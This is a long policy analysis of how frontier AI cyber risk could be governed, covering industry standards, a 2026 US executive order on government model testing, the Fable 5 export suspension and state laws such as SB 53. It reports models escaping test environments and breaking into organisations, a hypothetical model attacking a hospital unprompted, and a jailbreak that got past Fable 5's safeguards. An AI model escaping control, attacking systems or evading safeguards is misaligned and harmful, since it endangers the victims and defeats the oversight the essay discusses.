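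Studies disagree about how consistent scores are under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?* (Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores in five leading databases and found them fairly consistent, with a few exceptions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. The databases may be more consistent because they employ specialists and can consult one another's work.

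Consistent scores can also be poor guides to action. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that fixing flaws simply because they had high CVSS scores was no better than picking flaws at random. Most users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues knew about CVSS's problems and still found it useful.

The Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks will probably have the same problem, since "capability gain" is harder to judge than whether a user must open a message. Before it finishes the scale, the Forum could run a small test in which assessors at different companies score the same twenty jailbreaks, and then rewrite the factor they disagree on most.

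### PCI DSS: enforcement by contract

Card companies once had the problem that AI developers have now. Each had its own security programme, so a shop that took several cards faced several sets of rules. In December 2004 the major companies jointly issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it.

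The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. They can fine a merchant's bank, which passes the cost on to the merchant and can stop handling its payments. Large merchants generally need a formal assessment, while many small ones complete a questionnaire. The standard also makes CVSS, a voluntary score, binding in practice, because merchants that need an external security scan normally fail it if the scan finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher.

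Even so, compliance has been patchy. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported in its *Payment Security Report* that 55.4% were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016 but only 27.9% in 2019. The American retailer Target said assessors had certified it in September 2013, but thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it before the end of the year.

Verizon also reported for years that no company whose card breach it investigated had been fully compliant at the time. If a third of companies comply and compliance makes no difference, the chance that ten breached companies are all non-compliant is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. That suggests the standard helps, but the finding could also be explained by investigators looking much harder for lapses after a theft than assessors do in an ordinary year.

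PCI DSS only partly supports the industry's case, because the card companies wrote most of its rules for other firms to follow. A shop can't easily do without Visa, but no company has that kind of hold over all frontier developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft come closest, since they sell other developers' models through their cloud services. They could demand compliance from those developers, but they would then be policing their own competitors.

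### NERC CIP: industry drafts with legal force

American and Canadian power companies relied on voluntary reliability rules for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and a joint task force recommended making the rules mandatory. Congress did so in 2005. The industry's own body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), still drafts the standards and puts them to an industry vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a draft, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write the standard itself. FERC approved the first set of cybersecurity rules, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), in January 2008.

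Those rules had a large gap because they applied to "critical assets" and let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of power-plant owners and operators had reported any, compared with 63% of transmission owners. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, but these took effect only in July 2016. An AI standard that let each developer decide which of its models need a full cyber assessment would risk the same result.

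In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security rules. It is harder to establish whether the rules have prevented attacks. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a major blackout in North America, but such attacks are rare everywhere, and the clearest cases are those that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that the approved standards did not fully cover NIST's general cybersecurity guidance.

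NERC's history is good evidence that an industry can write detailed rules that a government will enforce. But it doesn't show that an industry can do so quickly, since the fixed criteria took effect more than seven years after Assante's letter.

### Members may write rules that suit them

Firms have captured safety standards before. In 1980 the American fire-protection association was about to approve plastic pipes, which competed with steel ones, for electrical wiring. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company responsible was not immune from antitrust liability.

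Only frontier developers have votes on the Forum's board, so they could shape its standard without packing a meeting. They could define a "hardened target" so strictly that no model qualifies, or adopt the test on which their own models look safest. They also compete with smaller developers, and expensive required tests would hurt those developers more.

Formal bodies offer some protection through open membership and limits on any one group. But taking part requires money and time, and a university usually can't pay staff to attend every meeting as a developer can. AISI or NIST could narrow the gap by supplying draft tests and publishing its objections when the industry weakens them. The best check may be to have developers propose the test for an ability and a more balanced committee set the threshold.

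### What rivals may agree on

Competition law allows rivals to write technical standards but restricts agreements on what they sell and when. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. The European Commission's guidelines are favourable to voluntary standards that anyone can help to write and use on fair terms. A binding standard therefore gets less protection.

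A good motive doesn't exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineering society once banned its members from bidding competitively, on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). If six developers agreed to hold back every model above some cyber-risk threshold, they would be limiting supply together, and a court might reject their safety argument too.

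The legal risk therefore depends on which parts of their policies the firms share. Common definitions and test methods are fairly safe, because each firm still decides what to sell. Common thresholds are riskier if crossing one automatically delays a product, and joint decisions on release are the riskiest. For this reason alone, an industry standard will tend to be strongest on definitions and tests.

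Even exchanging threat information creates some legal uncertainty. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but Meserole told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that firms need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law. Regulators could provide this guidance by publishing examples of permitted exchanges. An agreement to delay models would probably need more, such as a legal exemption or a government order that each firm obeys separately.

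### Outsiders and defectors

Half of the twelve companies with policies on METR's list are outside the Forum, including NVIDIA and xAI. The Chinese developers are also outside it, although Pistillo notes that 17 of them made their own broadly similar safety commitments in 2024. An attacker refused by every member can turn to a non-member's model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models only four to seven months older on cyber tasks.

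In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers. A public standard from INCITS would reach more companies, since any company could adopt it without joining a group of its rivals. Neither would bring in a company that saw an advantage in looser rules. But a standard that covers the most capable models could still give defenders several months to fix the vulnerabilities those models find.

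If a member breaks the rules, the others could expel it or cut it off from shared intelligence, but they would lose its findings too, and its models would be no safer. California's Senate Bill 53 may already provide a stronger sanction, since it would require a large developer that wrote the industry standard into its policy to comply with it. The developer could still escape the obligation by revising its policy.

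## The case for government testing before release

Under an industry standard, developers would still test their own models. In 2026 the United States set up a voluntary scheme in which government agencies also test them. The main dispute is over how much of the scheme the government keeps secret.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order sets out a scheme with five steps.

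1. **A benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST.
2. **A threshold.** The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
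3. **A designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition.
4. **Access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days end at the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as ending at the public release. If a developer gave its partners a model 60 days before the public launch, officials could have it 90 days before the launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an earlier draft included a request for access up to 90 days before release.

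The order sets no standard that a model must meet. Officials can study a covered model and help choose its first users, but the order gives them no power to demand better safeguards. Section 3, which contains all five steps, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. That limit applies only to Section 3, however, and Section 5 preserves any power that an agency already has under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

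### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary AI testing framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still secret in mid-October (CyberScoop, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

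CyberScoop describes the framework as an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and other unnamed AI companies. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests. The framework covers only the most advanced American models, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor, so it would miss any danger from cheaper or foreign ones.

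The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but by October the department's centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), had become the administration's main body for testing models, CyberScoop reported. The new name is consistent with a recent order that, according to ExecutiveGov, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

CAISI now publishes less than it did. In a letter released in June, the Republican senator Budd raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that the results were no longer being published (Khanna, 2026). Some findings still appear, though. Khanna's letter quotes a July evaluation in which CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop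 it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

### What officials could add

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the order because the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack, IBM reported. For example, if the NSA knows that a foreign intelligence service breaks into power companies by an unpublished method, it can test whether a new model can carry out that method, which the developer wouldn't know to try. This would fill a gap, since developers' own policies mostly leave out highly skilled attackers. But the knowledge helps only if it changes how the developer treats the model, and under the order, officials are to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

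Officials could also give every participating model the same test under the same conditions. A government team could then rank the models, which isn't possible when developers use different benchmarks. However, a classified ranking would not help customers or independent researchers, and a single benchmark has limits.

The third argument is that early access gives defenders time to prepare. The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches should come first. Suppose a new model can find an unknown flaw in the accountancy firm's mail server:

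- **Day 0:** officials get the model.
- **Day 5:** they find the flaw and tell the manufacturer.
- **Day 25:** the manufacturer issues a patch.
- **Day 30:** trusted partners get the model.
- **Day 60:** the public gets it.

Any firm that installs patches within five weeks is safe from this flaw before the public release. The accountancy firm, which puts off its updates, is worse off than before, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixes. So early access helps most where someone also helps small organisations install patches. The order tells CISA to make cyber tools and services easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

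Early access could also help the government carry out cyberattacks. Semafor's columnist thinks the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on upcoming AI abilities, including offensive cyber ones. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether those limits rule this out.

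### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

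The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat the test.

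#### The legal basis

The directive was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions it cited:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22** restricts exports for military-intelligence use by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.
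- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)** permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor fit for the directive, which applied to foreigners from every country and didn't explain what the military-intelligence use was. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

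The department's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. If that works, access to a model can gradually transfer the technology itself. The Harvard essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, though with difficulty, from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. It concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had called the authority plausible three days after the directive. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the licence requirement a week later.

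#### How long it lasted

Reports differ on how long the restrictions lasted, partly because they count different things. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, the figure given in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) uses 19 days, the time from when customers lost Fable 5 until they got it back on 1 July. Mythos 5 was unavailable for 14 days before the government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June. The "two weeks" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) and the "about three weeks" in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) look like loose roundings.

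#### Caution or arbitrary power

Export lawyers can defend the suspension. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This seems reasonable for a day or two but is harder to defend for 18 days, because checking whether older models can write the same exploit shouldn't take that long.

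Testing before release didn't prevent the suspension of Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says that by the end of June, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the same department that suspended the model. With a published rule on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, both parts of the department could have reached the same conclusion.

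To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His description sounds a lot like preclearance, which Section 3 of the order doesn't authorise.

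The suspension came seven weeks before the framework was final, so it is weak evidence of how the framework works, but it is better evidence that developers may not feel free to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. De Mooy thinks companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying would.

Five Democratic senators objected to the episode in a letter of 3 August, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published. They accept that the government may have had real security concerns, but they worry that customers will switch to Chinese models if they can't predict when they will lose access to an American one. They note that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but a hospital or bank that builds its systems on a model needs to know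 what could cut off its access.

### Planning around a secret threshold

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, agrees that government review of powerful models before release is reasonable. She objects to a review whose rules outsiders cannot read, and contrasts it with ordinary export controls. For decades, those controls have used published thresholds, such as encryption key length in bits or processor performance, so companies could work out their own obligations even though the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The Fable 5 directive instead applied export law through a confidential letter to one company.

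De Mooy's article, published by Tech Policy Press, asks five questions. The table compares the order's text with her proposals.

| Question | In the order | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified threshold | Publish the categories of ability, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's procedure |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days; nothing on when the clock starts or what happens at the end | A fixed maximum, after which the developer may release unless officials invoke a named legal power |
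| Who gets early access? | Partners whom the developer and the government select together | Published criteria; about 100 organisations have access now |
| How can a developer object? | No procedure, and no rights enforceable in court | Written reasons, a way out of any restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing required | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress, and prompt notice of restrictions |

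The order partly solves the planning problem, because a developer can ask officials about a model it is still building, though customers can't ask the government at all. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) also suggests that developers consider allowing for a 30-day access period in their release schedules. But De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

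Semafor's columnist gives the main defence of secrecy. He thinks critics are wrong to suspect that officials are hiding a finished safety test, because no such test exists yet. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress. And if the scheme mainly gives the government a head start in cyber conflict, officials would want to keep it private anyway. He concedes, though, that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence.

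This is a good argument for keeping the test tasks secret, especially since tasks based on real intelligence would reveal what the NSA knows. NIST already runs a public programme that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov. But the argument is weak when applied to the threshold. OpenAI publishes a description of its Critical level, and an adversary would learn little if the NSA published a similar one. If the science is as immature as the columnist thinks, outside experts also need to see the criteria to find mistakes in them.

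Developers can aim just below a published threshold, as De Mooy notes of the training compute thresholds in some laws and bills, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. A developer can keep a training run under the threshold, or add dangerous skills afterwards with little extra computing. She would therefore use any public number only as a first screen and leave the final judgment to classified tests. Her proposal to let a developer release a model when the time for testing runs out also carries a risk, because an understaffed agency might not finish testing a dangerous model, although under a voluntary scheme the developer can in principle already release it.

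### Other people to do the testing

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, would keep the threshold classified but change who applies it. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order expressly has the director set the threshold. It is less clear about who judges individual models, but it names nobody other than the director.

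Liu proposes two fixes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

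The first repair would make mistakes less likely. The centres are independent of the developers, but they already work for the agencies whose judgment they would check, and may hesitate to contradict a customer. The second repair would answer De Mooy's question about access. Neither would help a developer predict whether its model is covered.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want a much larger group of testers. Their letter of 13 October went to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also oversees AI policy for the White House. According to CyberScoop, the senators ask for

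- measurable standards for advanced AI, with CAISSI leading the work;
- more staff at CAISSI and NIST with expertise in AI, cybersecurity and evaluation;
- federal testing sites at CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories;
- a role in testing for universities, independent researchers and qualified private firms.

The letter responds to models that escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations. The senators want tests of whether a model can escape, and security standards for the places where developers train models and use them internally. These measures would go beyond the order's access stage, which starts at most 30 days before a model reaches partners and so never starts for a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

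Outside testers currently depend on the developers' goodwill. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that his organisation investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had invited it, and that non-disclosure agreements limit what its researchers may discuss. Federal testing sites could give outsiders access without a developer's invitation, but the developer would still have to hand over the model, and under the present scheme it can decline.

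### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for some of the work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

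The accord covers a danger that the executive order mostly misses, a model that attacks without instructions while still inside the company. But the accord's milestones rely on company teams and auditors, with no role for government testers. They also refer to each company's internal standards, so one auditor could approve controls that another would reject.

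## The case for binding legal requirements

A developer can decline any voluntary arrangement, including the government review that Executive Order 14409 set up. The president alone can't change that because, as De Mooy points out, an executive order can't create new duties or penalties unless a law already grants the power. Legislatures can create them, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Australia has announced one.

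### What a law adds to a promise

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to any company that trains a large enough model, whether or not the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or has signed a pledge. It also makes a company's policy binding, because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

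California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If delaying a model by a week costs such a company $50 million, the prospect of a single Californian fine won't make it wait, though the prospect of fines for several violations or a court case might.

Unlike the White House's testing framework, laws are also made in public. Companies can still weaken them, but voters and other outsiders can see what changed and why. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded how SB 53's supporters narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers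 the law covers.

Information collected under a law may still be secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary.

### The regimes compared

The three state laws on frontier developers have much in common, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. SB 813 would instead set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), so two of the columns below don't apply to it. Australia's government announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan's six duties and the many details still undecided.

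| Regime | Whom it covers | Cyber risk | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | One of four risks that the Code always requires developers to assess | Developer | EU AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
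| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Developer | State officials | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI risks | Part of AI risk in general | – | The state designates the assessors | – | Before the governor in September 2026 |
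| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Developer | State officials, who can also make rules | $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Developer | Independent auditors and state officials | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed in 2026; Illinois laws normally start the next 1 January |
| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia, not yet defined | Part of "serious risks", not yet defined | Undecided | A new regulator, the Australian AI Safety Institute and independent evaluators | "Significant", amount undecided | No date |

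The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties.

### No common cyber threshold

The laws in force require each developer to write its own policy, publish at least part of it, and follow it, but none sets a level of cyber ability at which every developer must act.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. This sets how severe the harm must be, but the only condition on its likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". For capability thresholds, a developer's framework must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so the developer chooses them. It can change them later if it publishes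 the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also leaves out much of the cyber risk that developers worry about. Its definition covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but has no such clause for help with hacking. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the cyber clause doesn't apply if a gang directs a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a hundred hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum's members broadly agree that autonomous attacks and help for unskilled attackers are both dangerous, but the law covers only the first. A developer can still include the second in its framework voluntarily.

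The EU's Code covers both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the Code closely, defines cyber offence to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". But METR notes that the framework's risk tiers and their safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice".

METR's suggested cyber tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would have to secure the weights against most malicious attackers, and before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced cyber abilities. If one company adopted this threshold and another chose 40 hours, a model that solves 20-hour challenges half the time would trigger safeguards only at the first company, and both could be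 following the Code. The AI Office could object to the second company's reasoning, which gives Europe more control than California has, but the Office has no common threshold to enforce.

A shared standard could usefully copy SB 53's treatment of publicly available information. The law disregards information that a model provides if people can already get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A rival's model release therefore can't change what counts as already available, whereas it can under Amazon's policy.

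The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, could go further. It would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those requirements could include a common cyber threshold, but the bill doesn't mandate one. The bill would also count a model's help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk if that help isn't publicly available, which would close much of the gap in SB 53.

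The bill also has a general test for adequate safeguards, which must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $1 billion. An assessor who put the chance at 15% would fail the same model, because the expected damage would be $15 billion. Disagreement over such estimates is the usual difficulty with risk thresholds.

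### Slow revision and small firms

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, so the legislature does not have to pass a new law every time the tests improve. Its rule on coverage is less flexible because the figure of 10²⁶ operations is written into the statute. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update that figure, but only the legislature can change it.

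Developers can revise their own policies within weeks. A law can come closer to that speed by leaving the details to an agency, or to an industry body that an agency oversees, as with the NERC CIP rules. The FRONTIER Act would use an agency, but its summary mentions only a power to increase the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that number every year, it would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. An agency that could only raise the thresholds couldn't extend the law to cover it.

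The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these laws than to AI regulation in general. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But very few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company with $400 million in revenue does so, SB 53 requires it to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents, but not to write a framework.

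The exemption has its own drawback, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has little revenue. A start-up could raise $3 billion, spend it on a powerful model and earn almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating a developer as large if it has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development over three years. The start-up would then count as large once its revenue passed $50 million, rather than $500 million.

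### One incident, several reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its released models has broken into a hospital's network while doing routine work for a customer. Nobody told the model to attack. The hospital lost access to its records for a day, and the delay in treatment injured a patient. The hospital now has its records back, and the danger has passed.

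| Regime | Why the incident counts | First report due | Recipient | If nobody had been hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March (5 days) | EU AI Office | Probably still counts |
| California | Loss of control causing bodily injury | 16 March (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | Generally doesn't count |
| New York | Loss of control causing bodily injury | 4 March (72 hours) | State authorities | Generally doesn't count |
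| Illinois | Loss of control causing bodily injury | 4 March (72 hours) | State authorities | Generally doesn't count |
| Australia's plan | "Incident" not yet defined | "Rapidly" | Australian Government | Undecided |

The deadlines would depend on how serious the incident was. If the hospital's systems were still down and patients were in imminent danger, California would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's Code gives developers only two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

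The reports would repeat much of the same information. A report to California includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report under the EU's Code gives a fuller account, including the causes and the developer's response, and is followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer could write one thorough account by 4 March and send it to everyone, so the repeated paperwork is a fairly small burden. Deciding whether the incident counts under several definitions, in the middle of an investigation, probably takes more work.

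The last column of the table shows that some incidents could go unreported in California, which is a bigger problem than duplication. Without the injury, the state would require a report only if the harm was catastrophic or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet either condition. Lawmakers who want to learn from near misses should fix the definition of a reportable incident before debating whether the deadline should be three days or fifteen.

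SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services reduce duplicate reporting by designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the federal rules then satisfies California's as well. The clause doesn't cover reports made to New York or the EU. But other states could copy it, and Congress could then create a single reporting channel without overriding any state law.

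Two proposals would improve what developers report and to whom. OpenAI wants companies to notify the victim promptly in writing when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. SB 53's incident reports go to the state, so the victim might have to work out for itself what had happened. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use information against the company that volunteered it. These protections could make companies more candid, but if they are too broad, a careless developer could protect itself by reporting early.

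### One risk report for three regimes

Regular reports are easier to combine than incident reports, because developers can plan them in advance. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) design a single report intended to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. It covers the risks of models that companies use internally. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

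Under the template, a developer writes a report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this is safe. The report generally needs to cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. The report sets out indicators for each combination of three risk factors and two threat vectors, one of which is an insider who misuses the model. Developers would mainly send the insider indicators to regulators in confidence, since publishing them could help an insider avoid detection.

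Judging by the template, regulators can receive comparable information without identical laws. Developers' conclusions still wouldn't be comparable, because each developer would judge the risk by its own thresholds. Regulators would also have to accept the report.

### One federal law or several state laws

In the United States, the main dispute is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. For three years, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

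The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison only partly supports critics' fear that a federal law would be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

| Subject | Great American AI Act draft | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
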